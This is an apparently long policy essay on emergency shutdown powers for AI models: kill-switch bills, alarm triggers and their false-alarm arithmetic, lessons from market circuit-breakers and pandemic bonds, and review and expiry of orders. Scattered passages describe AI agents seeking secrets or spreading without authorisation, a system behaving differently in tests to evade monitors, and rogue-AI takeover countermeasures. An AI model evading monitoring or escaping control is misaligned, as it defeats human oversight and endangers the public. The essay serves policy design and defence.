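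ControlAI supports the US bill and helped to write the British clause, but it does not appear to think an off-switch is enough. Sobel's clause would also have required the government to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI" that could escape human oversight. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the clause could have been the first to define superintelligence in law. Legislators would have read about this larger danger even when there was no emergency, but the reports would not have obliged anyone to reduce it.

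Miller, whose company monitors AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, thinks the warnings come earlier. One of the company's agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, the British bill would let the company decide whether to report the attempt. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar complaint about the government's promises that autumn. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims.

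Other critics have the opposite concern, that governments regulate too early. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that the law should generally deal with harms as they appear. An emergency order issued after an incident is closer to that principle than requiring a licence to release a model. The yearly rules on off-switches are harder to reconcile with it, because they would burden companies that have harmed nobody.

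Yet an order might have no effect without those rules. Sobel's clause required regular exercises because, without practice, nobody can be sure that the rules have worked. The US bill requires companies to maintain an off-switch but not to rehearse using it, and the department's detailed standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. Unless the Secretary added a duty to rehearse, a company might not discover a fault in its off-switch until an emergency order arrived.

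## Choosing the trigger: evidence, false alarms and automatic rules

Even a well-rehearsed off-switch needs a trigger. Legislators can base the trigger on harm already done, observed behaviour, a measured capability or an official's judgement. Whichever they choose, they give up some speed, accuracy or accountability.

Harm is the easiest trigger to check afterwards, because deaths and losses leave records. It rarely produces a false alarm, although people may dispute whether an AI system caused the harm. But it allows action only late, once the harm has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, includes a threshold of $100 million in economic damage. If an attack has caused $1 million in damage and that figure doubles every two days, the damage will reach the threshold in about 13 days and $200 million only two days later.

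Observed behaviour, such as a system ignoring a stop command or copying itself to a server without permission, can justify an order before anyone has lost money. But such behaviour often has an ordinary explanation. A stop command may fail because of a network fault, and an agent may copy files because an engineer asked for a backup. Somebody has to interpret the records to tell the difference, and usually only the developer has them.

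A measured capability can trigger action before a system has done anything. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and some companies' policies require stronger safeguards after certain test results. Such an early trigger is less accurate, because a model that could help with an attack may never do so, and a weak test may miss an ability that a skilled user later brings out. A capability also lasts as long as the model does, so an order based on capability alone would have no natural end. Capability thresholds seem better suited to permanent duties than to emergency orders.

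An official using their own judgement can weigh all of this evidence and act in cases that nobody listed. The World Health Organization, for example, relies on its director-general's judgement to decide whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Judgement may be the fastest trigger or the slowest, depending on how much the official fears being wrong. The public knows whom to blame for the decision but has no fixed standard to compare it with, which was one of the problems with the order against Fable 5.

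A law can also combine these triggers, for example by letting suspicious behaviour justify a brief restriction but requiring more evidence for a shutdown. The amount of extra evidence needed depends on how often alarms are false.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a monitoring system examines unusual events at AI companies and raises an alarm about some of them. The base rate, *b*, is the share of those events that are real emergencies. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless events that also set it off. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

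p = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 1 percent, *s* is 95 percent and *f* is 5 percent. Out of 10,000 events, 100 are real emergencies, and the system detects 95 of them. It also raises false alarms for 495 of the 9,900 harmless events. Although the system classifies 95 percent of events correctly, only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are real, because harmless events are so much more common.

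Whether 16 percent is enough depends on what the official plans to do. Let C be the cost of a needless order, and L the net harm that a needed order avoids, after subtracting the damage the order itself does. Acting on an alarm gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which can be rearranged as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needed order would avoid a net $3 billion of harm. If a needless shutdown costs $1 billion, the official should act only when the chance of a real emergency is above 25 percent, so this alarm isn't enough. If a needless slowdown costs $0.1 billion, the threshold falls to about 3 percent and the alarm is easily enough.

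That comparison assumes that slowing a model avoids as much harm as stopping it, which favours the slowdown. But with a 16 percent chance that the alarm is real, the slowdown pays for itself if it avoids a little over $0.5 billion of harm, about a sixth of the amount assumed.

The results change a great deal with the inputs:

| Invented figures | Chance that an alarm is real | Shutdown worthwhile (above 25%)? | Slowdown worthwhile (above about 3%)? |
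|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1%, s = 95%, f = 5% | 16% | No | Yes |
| b = 0.1%, s = 95%, f = 5% | 1.9% | No | No |
| b = 5%, s = 95%, f = 5% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| b = 1%, s = 95%, f = 1% | 49% | Yes | Yes |

Nobody knows the true base rate for AI emergencies, and the table suggests that this matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If real emergencies are ten times rarer than in the first example, even a slowdown is no longer worthwhile.

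If officials ran a second test with the same error rates on the 590 alarms, about 90 of the real ones and 25 of the false ones would pass. The chance that a remaining alarm is real would be about 78 percent, enough to justify the shutdown. But the second test would wrongly dismiss about five real emergencies, and if harm doubles every two days, a day spent on the test would multiply it by about 1.4. The second test must also be independent of the first. If both use the same company log, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the chance that a remaining alarm is real will be lower than 78 percent.

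These figures support making mild, reversible measures automatic. An alarm could slow a model or suspend an account at once, since waiting for an official's approval would delay the response to every real alarm, and a mistaken slowdown can be lifted within hours. Most shutdowns ordered on the original alarm alone would be needless, so a person should look for more evidence first. Officials could use the time gained by the automatic measures for this second check.

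Automatic measures still need limits. In the first example, five in every six slowdowns are needless, and a company that goes through one every week has a strong motive to make its alarms less sensitive. A slowdown that ends after, say, 24 hours unless an official extends it would be less disruptive and would make that official accountable for the extension.

Choosing the threshold is partly a political decision. A legislature that settles on 25 percent accepts up to three needless shutdowns for every needed one. If it leaves the official to estimate C and L, a high enough estimate of L can justify a shutdown on almost any evidence. An official who believes that $1 trillion is at stake needs only a 0.1 percent chance of a real emergency to defend a $1 billion shutdown. The legislature could publish a method for estimating both figures in advance, but it would also be guessing, and its estimates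 would become outdated.

### Trading halts in China and the United States

Stock exchanges have long used circuit-breakers, which stop trading when a share index moves too far in one day. The main objection is that they may cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. Traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell before it does, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

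China's stock-market circuit-breaker lasted four trading days. *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that from the start of 2016, a move of more than 5 percent in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7 percent closed the market for the rest of the day. Falling prices closed the market on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January. On the Thursday, selling intensified after the 15-minute pause, and the market closed after about 14 minutes of actual trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016).

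The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the circuit-breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts complained that the limits were too low and too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day.

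American exchanges had made a similar mistake and took years to correct it, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6 percent in one day, but none was triggered until 27 October 1997. That afternoon, a drop of about 4.5 percent stopped trading for half an hour. The Dow kept falling when trading resumed, and the rule closed the market for the day when the loss reached about 7 percent. The first drop was not extraordinary, since the index had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

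The exchanges then raised the limits to 10, 20 and 30 percent. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes, without triggering a market-wide halt. Even a slightly larger fall would not have triggered one, because it was after 2:30 in the afternoon, when the rule no longer allowed a halt at 10 percent. In 2012 the exchanges changed the limits to 7, 13 and 20 percent, measured by the broader S&P 500 index. The first two limits each stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

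Those limits were first triggered in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, too soon for any official to have decided on it. The index fell further after every pause but never reached 13 percent. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at either of the first two limits and thought the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.

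The exchanges and trading firms behind that report were assessing their own rule. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates almost to zero between the second and third halts, so not all the credit belongs to the circuit-breaker. Research on the same month is broadly favourable, with some reservations. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, finds that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. Hui Chen and co-authors are more sceptical. MIT Sloan reports that, in their theoretical model, prices were generally lower in a market with a circuit-breaker than in one without.

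The two countries' rules differed most at a fall of 7 percent, when China closed its markets for the day and the United States paused trading for 15 minutes, with another six percentage points to go before the next limit. The markets differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that severity explains the different outcomes. But it is consistent with the arithmetic, because a short pause does little harm if it turns out to be needless and gives traders less reason to rush. The American evidence also can't show whether there is a magnet effect near the 20 percent limit, because prices have never approached it under the current rule.

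An AI law could borrow the wide gaps between steps and also the regular tests. American exchanges must take part in at least two of the four tests held each year. In March 2020, all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading on time. But the Chicago exchange for share-index futures stopped its trading manually, about a minute later, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. A rule to slow an AI model would be similarly delayed if any step still depended on a phone call.

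### Pandemic bonds

An automatic rule can also be slow. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up a fund to send money quickly to poor countries facing a large outbreak. Part of the fund was an insurance scheme financed largely by "pandemic bonds". Investors earned interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they lost some or all of their money and the Bank passed it to the affected countries. Meenan explains in *The future of pandemic financing* that investors wanted an unambiguous, objective description of when they would lose their money. They were unlikely to accept a trigger that depended on the Bank's judgement of how serious an outbreak was.

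For a coronavirus, the conditions in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) included at least 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases. At least 12 weeks also had to pass after the outbreak began. The growth calculation then needed two weeks of data and a few days of analysis. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* points out that no payment could arrive in less than 14 weeks, although the Bank's brochure had promised money "within days of an outbreak".

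For the purposes of the bonds, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019. On 9 April 2020 the company that checked the conditions ruled that growth in the eligible countries was not yet exponential. By the time Gulf Times reported the decision, more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. A week after the ruling, the company found that the outbreak had met every condition, 107 days after it began. The first $63.34 million arrived on 24 April, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*. The Bank divided a total of $195.84 million among 64 countries on 27 April, and the last of it reached them by the end of September.

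The Bank notes in its defence that the eligible countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid out. Meenan replies that those cases came from 59 countries, so signs of a severe crisis in many countries were visible much earlier. He adds that the bonds might easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

That had already happened with Ebola. The bonds paid nothing for the outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, because no neighbouring country had reached 20 deaths. The same fund had cash that a committee could spend at its discretion. The committee released $61.4 million for that outbreak and an earlier one in the same country, and the money moved within days of each approval. In this case the discretionary part of the scheme was faster and more accurate than the automatic part.

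The bonds failed partly because an outbreak had to meet every condition at once. If a trigger has seven conditions and a real emergency has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each, the emergency will meet all seven only about 70 percent of the time. Each extra condition reduces false alarms, but it also causes the trigger to miss more real emergencies and may add a delay. Legislators drafting an AI trigger will also be tempted to add conditions, to reassure companies that a shutdown will be rare.

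*The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four schemes for financing the response to epidemics, including this one, and concluded that flaws in design and use had kept them from delivering what they promised. But other automatic insurance has worked well. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay. According to the Center for Global Development, the trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments could measure at once. An automatic trigger needs a measurement that is quick, simple and closely related to the harm, and it isn't obvious that AI has one.

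### Evidence that a company or an AI system can influence

The S&P 500 is close to an ideal trigger for halting trading. An outside company calculates it every second from the share prices of 500 large companies. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group preferred it to the price of any single traded product, because a temporary surge of orders can distort one price much more easily than the whole index. The index also has a long history, and it has fallen by 7 percent or more on only 16 days since 1962. Nobody calculates an index of danger from AI, and no comparable record exists from which to estimate a base rate.

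The main difference is that the company facing an order often produces the evidence for it. A developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and sets how sensitive its alarms are. It can choose an easier test or describe a worrying event as part of an experiment, and the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would give it an incentive to do the latter. It may do this without being dishonest, since engineers who expect an alarm to be false will usually find a reason why it was. Inspectors with direct access to the records would help, as would alarms at cloud companies or at organisations under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

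Unlike a natural disaster, an AI system might also influence the evidence, since it may behave differently in tests than in use. If a dangerous system hides its behaviour well enough to cut the detection rate from 95 percent to 10 percent, the monitors catch 10 real emergencies out of 100 instead of 95. The number of false alarms stays at 495, so the chance that an alarm is real drops from 16 percent to about 2 percent, which is too low to justify even a slowdown.

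Outsiders could also set off the alarm on purpose. A rival company or a hostile state that knew the exact trigger might fake signs of loss of control to slow a model that hospitals use. A secret trigger would be harder to exploit, but the public would not know what it had consented to. A legislature could publish the type of evidence required and the measure it triggers, and leave the details of the tests to an independent technical body that legislators can question in private. This would weaken public consent somewhat, though less than a wholly secret rule would.

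A trading halt also stops the danger it addresses, because prices on an exchange can't fall while nobody is trading there. A slowed AI model can still do harm at a lower speed, and any copies elsewhere keep running. To stop those copies, officials need to know whose they are and where they run. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. Establishing who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response, but participants learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

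In the July breach, a rule that cut the agents off from the internet at OpenAI's first alert would have acted perhaps a day sooner than people did, which would still have been too late. To act in time, the rule would have needed an earlier trigger, such as the agents' first unauthorised contact with another company's systems. OpenAI could have installed such a cut-off without legislation, and a few needless interruptions to an internal test would have done little harm.

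### Measures too destructive to automate

Measures against an AI system that has already spread around the world are at the other extreme. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice: a nuclear pulse to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

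The pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground. Each weapon's strongest effects cover a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that blanketing the continental United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know without trying it how much equipment would fail. The attack might well leave shielded datacentres running while destroying the power grid that people need to survive and fight back. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

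In the formula, L is the harm the order prevents minus the harm it causes. If the pulse hurts people more than it hurts the AI system, L is negative even when the emergency is real, and no level of certainty can justify the order. Vermeer makes essentially this point when he insists that the cure must not be worse than the disease. A better alarm cannot solve that problem, because it only improves the evidence of an emergency, and the remedy is also in doubt.

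Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still enormously harmful, since banks, hospitals, public safety services and armed forces depend on it. It might also be impossible, because the network has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and its operators built it to route around failures. Most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States, so their cooperation would be hard to get quickly. A capable AI system might find other routes even as people lost their connections. A successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

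Defensive AI programs would do less damage if they worked. One kind would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers this option relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A defensive program might lose if it were tightly restricted, but giving it enough freedom to win may make it impossible to control. If a false alarm released it automatically, the program could itself cause a loss of control.

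Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a datacentre, which he suggests would do far less damage where officials know which machines are involved. The paper gives good reason not to trigger any of these three options automatically, and to doubt whether even a deliberate decision to use them would help, but it doesn't show that every strong measure is useless.

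Vermeer considers only actions that one country could take without lengthy talks, and argues that coordination before a crisis could make other responses possible. For measures on this scale, a trigger is probably the least useful thing to settle in advance. It would help more to decide which governments must agree and how to warn the other nuclear powers before anyone acts.

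## Review, appeal and expiry after an emergency order

Even with a well-chosen trigger, officials will sometimes shut down a harmless system. A legislature that allows fast orders therefore usually adds checks that apply once the order is in force: published reasons, notice to the legislature, court review, an expiry date, compensation and an independent inquiry. These provide much of the protection that was skipped in order to act quickly, but they start too late to undo some of the damage.

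### What later checks can repair

Requiring written reasons is the least burdensome safeguard. The official has to record the evidence when signing the order, because it is easy to think of a better justification later. If most of that evidence is published within days, the company can learn what to fix and outsiders can compare its model with others. Published reasons help much less when the important evidence is secret.

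Notice of an emergency order lets elected members object while the order is still in force, but it is more useful when a compulsory vote follows. Six days after the order against Fable 5, four members of the House sent the Commerce Department twelve questions, but they had no power to lift the order.

A court can cancel an unlawful order, and later officials can learn from its ruling where the limits are. Judges can also examine whether the official reason for an order is the real one. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, urges American courts to do this more often when they review emergency measures, by holding hearings on the evidence and letting challengers see more of the government's files. The Supreme Court did something similar when it rejected the first Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. This kind of review would suit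 an order that looks like a vendetta, but it takes time, and a short order may expire before any judge rules on it. A claim for compensation can allow the case to continue after the order expires, because the parties still have money in dispute.

Compensation works best for losses that appear in the accounts. Suppose a company earns $20 a month from each of a million subscribers, and a mistaken order takes its service offline for 18 days. It loses about $12 million in subscriptions. If a tenth of its subscribers leave for good when they would have stayed another two years, it loses a further $48 million. The company can easily prove the first loss, but would struggle to prove that the order caused the second. Its customers lose too, and a hospital that postponed operations may not be able to put a price on the delay. Compensating a company for the suspension of a product that really was dangerous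 would also reward carelessness.

An expiry date ends an order even if nobody acts to lift it, and requires the official to justify keeping it, but it can't restore the time already lost. An inquiry takes longer, perhaps a year, but investigators can interview everyone involved and establish whether the danger was real. The findings come too late to help the company concerned, but they can be used to improve the trigger before the next emergency. Investigators will need the model and its records, so the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve both may be more useful than it looks.

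These checks mainly guard against orders that officials should never have made. The opposite mistake is to lift a justified order. If a judge cancels an order and somebody then uses the model to spread a disease, no later ruling can undo the deaths, and the victims may have nobody to sue. The company also has an advantage in court because it can argue against the order, while the people the order protects don't know that they would be harmed without it. A judge can reduce the risk of harm by delaying a ruling's effect for a few days or by replacing a shutdown with a narrower restriction. The official should also be free to issue a new order if new evidence appears.

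### Ackerman's rising majorities

The most developed design for ending emergencies on time is Bruce Ackerman's system of rising majorities. Ackerman (2004) wrote *The Emergency Constitution* in response to the attacks of September 2001 and the detentions that followed. He accepts that a government must act forcefully after an attack, partly to reassure a frightened public, but tries to stop it from keeping the extra powers once the fear has passed.

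Under Ackerman's calendar, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority of legislators votes to continue it for two or three months. After that, a two-month extension requires 60 percent of the vote, the next two-month extension 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact numbers.

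The rising majorities are meant to change how politicians behave as well as how they vote. A legislator who doubts the need for a state of emergency can support it at first, when opposition looks unpatriotic, and later say that two extensions were enough. A president who knows he will soon need votes from the other party has a reason to use his powers sparingly. If the state of emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls gradually, on the same two-month schedule, so the government cannot immediately start again with a bare majority.

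The table applies this calendar to an order issued on 12 June 2026 (the date of the order against Fable 5) and kept in force for a year. It assumes that Congress is sitting, the first approval lasts two months and all 435 House members vote. The Senate would need the same percentages.

| Vote needed by | Share required | Votes in the House | Order may continue until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | More than half | 218 | 19 August 2026 |
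| 19 August 2026 | 60% | 261 | 19 October 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | 70% | 305 | 19 December 2026 |
| 19 December 2026 | 80% | 348 | 19 February 2027 |
| 19 February 2027 | 80% | 348 | 19 April 2027 |
| 19 April 2027 | 80% | 348 | 19 June 2027 |

The real order lasted 18 days, so it would have needed only the first of these votes. Congress would probably have approved it, since the president's party controlled both chambers. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose letter gave no reasons, would have had to explain the order within a week, in public or at least to members of both parties. If he had failed to persuade Congress, both models could have returned after seven days.

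An order lasting a year would need six votes, the last three requiring an 80 percent majority. From December, 88 members of the House could end it. Few orders would pass all six votes unless the danger was obvious to nearly everyone.

The scheduled vote does not constrain an order that lasts less than a week. An official could suspend a model for six days, withdraw the order before the vote and issue another a few days later. An AI law that copied this design would need to treat repeated orders against the same model as a single order.

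Legislators also need to know what they are voting on, and a president who needs 80 percent of their votes has a strong incentive to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose one of them. After the emergency, the opposition would lead a public inquiry that had to report within a year.

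Ackerman gives judges a smaller part. He doubts that they can stop a panic, and recalls that the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in 1944. The survivors waited until 1988 for compensation of $20,000 each. He would normally keep courts out of the first decision to declare an emergency and have them concentrate on enforcing its end. If the law required a vote of 80 to 20 to extend the emergency, and a president tried to continue after a vote of 75 to 25, a judge could see that the power had expired without assessing any secret intelligence. Ackerman also admires a French rule that the president must consult the constitutional court before using emergency powers. The president can ignore the court's opinion, but the public can read it.

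South Africa has a simple version of the rising majorities. A simple majority of its parliament can approve an emergency and extend it once for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, and could have extended an emergency forever without any opposition votes. He prefers rising majorities to a fixed end date, which Poland adopted after its experience of emergency rule in the 1980s. A Polish emergency can last 90 days, plus one extension of 60. Ackerman objects that the power then ends even if the danger hasn't, which invites the government to break the law.

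His condition that officials may declare an emergency only after an actual attack fits AI badly. He includes it because security services always report some danger and outsiders can't check secret reports. The rule would have prevented the order against Fable 5, but, like the AI Kill Switch Act, it would make officials wait until somebody had misused a dangerous model. For AI, a legislature might allow earlier action but require the first vote sooner when no harm has occurred.

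Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, a reply to Ackerman, grants that the rising majorities might work but thinks they leave open the harder question of what the government may do during the emergency. That objection matters for AI too, because a year of restrictions on one dangerous feature may do less damage than a week-long shutdown of a model that hospitals depend on. Yet under a schedule based only on time, the shutdown would end without a vote, while the milder restrictions would need six. The majority required should probably depend on the order's severity as well as how long it has lasted.

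### Britain's strict law and America's loose one

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The government can use this power only if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur and threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and each measure must be proportionate. The regulations cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down.

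Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and the Act provides for recalling Parliament if it is not sitting. Even approved regulations end after 30 days. The government can then make new ones, again with Parliament's approval, so a year-long emergency would require about a dozen votes in each House. But each vote needs only a simple majority, and a government with a safe majority could keep winning them.

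The Act defines damage to include the disruption of communications, energy, money and health services, so ministers could arguably already use it to shut down a datacentre in a grave AI emergency. However, it doesn't require anyone to install an off-switch beforehand.

UK governments have avoided using the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers said they knew about the virus early enough to pass ordinary legislation. Parliament passed a new act within days, but ministers based most of the lockdown rules on a 1984 public health law with weaker controls. The first national rules for England took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days later. Under the 2004 Act, they would have lapsed by then without approval. Its stricter review may have encouraged ministers to choose a different law.

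The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to bring similar discipline. Congress had found that emergencies stayed in force for decades, and that one declared during the Korean War had served as the basis for an embargo against Cuba. The Act ended the powers that rested on those old declarations. A president must now publish each declaration and name the statutes he intends to use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Every six months, both chambers are supposed to consider ending it. Originally they could end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

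The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had overruled a decision to let an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision like this only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so a president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Under Ackerman's calendar, by contrast, just over a fifth of either chamber could end an emergency after six months.

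In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell well short of the required two-thirds. A resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency became law in April 2023 only because President Biden signed it.

Most emergency declarations stay in force. Little (2025) points out that the United States has been in a continuous state of emergency since November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists a renewal of Carter's emergency in November 2025. Another emergency over Iran lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president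 then continued it anyway.

The number of national emergencies in force has grown. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported a congressional count of 30 in force on 1 February 2019. According to Little, there were around 40 in January 2025. By July 2025 there were about 50. The number at the end of 2026 is probably similar, since presidents rarely let an emergency lapse.

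The renewals show that a duty to give reasons can achieve little alone. In September 2024 President Biden extended the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks, in a notice reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. The explanation began "Because the terrorist threat continues", and offered no evidence that a reader could check. Diamond describes a more contentious case, in which President Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy production on his first day back in office in 2025. He renewed it a year later without further explanation, while his administration was obstructing new wind farms.

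Courts have often refused to decide whether an emergency is real, treating that as a political question. They are more willing to ask whether a statute permits the measure, as the Supreme Court did when it rejected the tariffs. Such review helps little when the statute requires only that the president declare an emergency.

### Evidence from other countries

A written limit may also fail because governments ignore it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations worldwide and identified 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unconstitutional. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

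This suggests that adding approvals on paper will not by itself restrain a government that is willing to skip them. It doesn't show that a second vote causes abuse, because every extra requirement is another rule to break, so the same behaviour may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

Two of the three researchers also studied the aftermath of natural disasters, which governments can't invent as an excuse for taking power. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it then gained, for example to censor the press, suspend rights or dissolve parliament. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected, national income, type of government and other differences.

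Disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government greater emergency powers, and the power to suspend basic rights seemed to account for most of the difference. In severe disasters, those countries also tended to have more violations of physical rights, such as freedom from torture. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear effect on deaths overall.

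The researchers interpret this as evidence that governments use the extra powers for other purposes. They may be right, but the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which is odd if the use of emergency powers caused the deaths. Countries with broad powers may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for. The scores did not cover expiry dates or later inquiries, so a legislature can't use the study to judge whether those work. The study supports Cole's view that the breadth of a power deserves as much attention as its duration, though suspending an AI service is far less dangerous to a democracy than closing its parliament.

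### Whether review makes officials hesitate

An official who expects a hostile inquiry may wait for better evidence while the harm grows. Even though review happens after the order, it could therefore delay the order and undo part of the speed gained through pre-authorisation.

In the earlier example, a needless shutdown cost $1 billion and a needed one avoided a net $3 billion of harm, so the official should have acted when the chance that a shutdown was needed exceeded 25 percent. If blame for a needless shutdown makes the official treat its cost as $2 billion, that threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 3), or 40 percent. The official then ignores alarms that fall between 25 and 40 percent, which deserved action.

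Examining failures to act as closely as mistaken orders would be a better remedy for that pressure than abolishing review, which would also remove the reason to be careful. If blame for doing nothing also doubles the weight the official gives to the harm avoided, the threshold returns to 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 percent. In practice the two kinds of blame will never balance exactly, and a needless shutdown is easier to notice than an ignored warning, so the inquiry would have to look at rejected alarms as well as orders.

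Reviewers can also judge the decision by what the official knew at the time and reserve personal penalties for dishonesty or gross carelessness. This departs from Gross, who wants officials to fear punishment because they are acting outside the law. An official using a power the legislature has already granted should not need the same courage to act.

Compensation raises a similar difficulty. Ackerman would pay wrongly detained people from the security services' own budget, to give the services a financial reason to release them quickly. But one mistaken shutdown of an AI system could cost more than a small agency spends in a year, so the agency's director might never dare to order one. The government could pay for the first few days from general funds and charge the agency only for delay after that. The director could then act quickly, but would still have a reason not to take 18 days to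 lift an order.

### An emergency with no natural end

All these arrangements assume that the danger will eventually pass, as when a flood recedes or a war ends. But a model that can help people attack power grids will still be able to do so next year, and by then several others may be able to as well. An official could therefore truthfully report at each renewal that the danger remained.

Ackerman saw the same problem in the "war on terrorism", which he expected never to end. His answer depends on public fear fading after an attack, so that legislators feel able to vote no. With AI, the danger might instead grow while people get used to it. The rising majorities required for renewal would then make an order hardest to renew when it was most needed, and 88 members of the House could block renewal and allow a dangerous model back on the market.

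A legislature could avoid some of this by tying the order to safeguards instead of capability. The company would get its model back once the safeguards passed a stated test, even though the model's underlying abilities remained. Some dangers also shrink as others adapt. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, the first weeks are the most dangerous because engineers haven't yet fixed the flaws. An order could last long enough for them to make most of the repairs and then expire. This approach is less promising for biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them can't be fixed in a few weeks.

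If the danger remains after that, it calls for permanent rules, but the emergency power may end up serving as those rules by default. The American export regulations used against Fable 5 are an example. The main statute behind them expired in August 2001, and President Bush kept them in force by declaring an emergency. Congress did not pass a full replacement until 2018. For those 17 years, officials ran an ordinary licensing system under an emergency declaration that the president renewed annually. The Brennan Center lists another renewal in August 2025.

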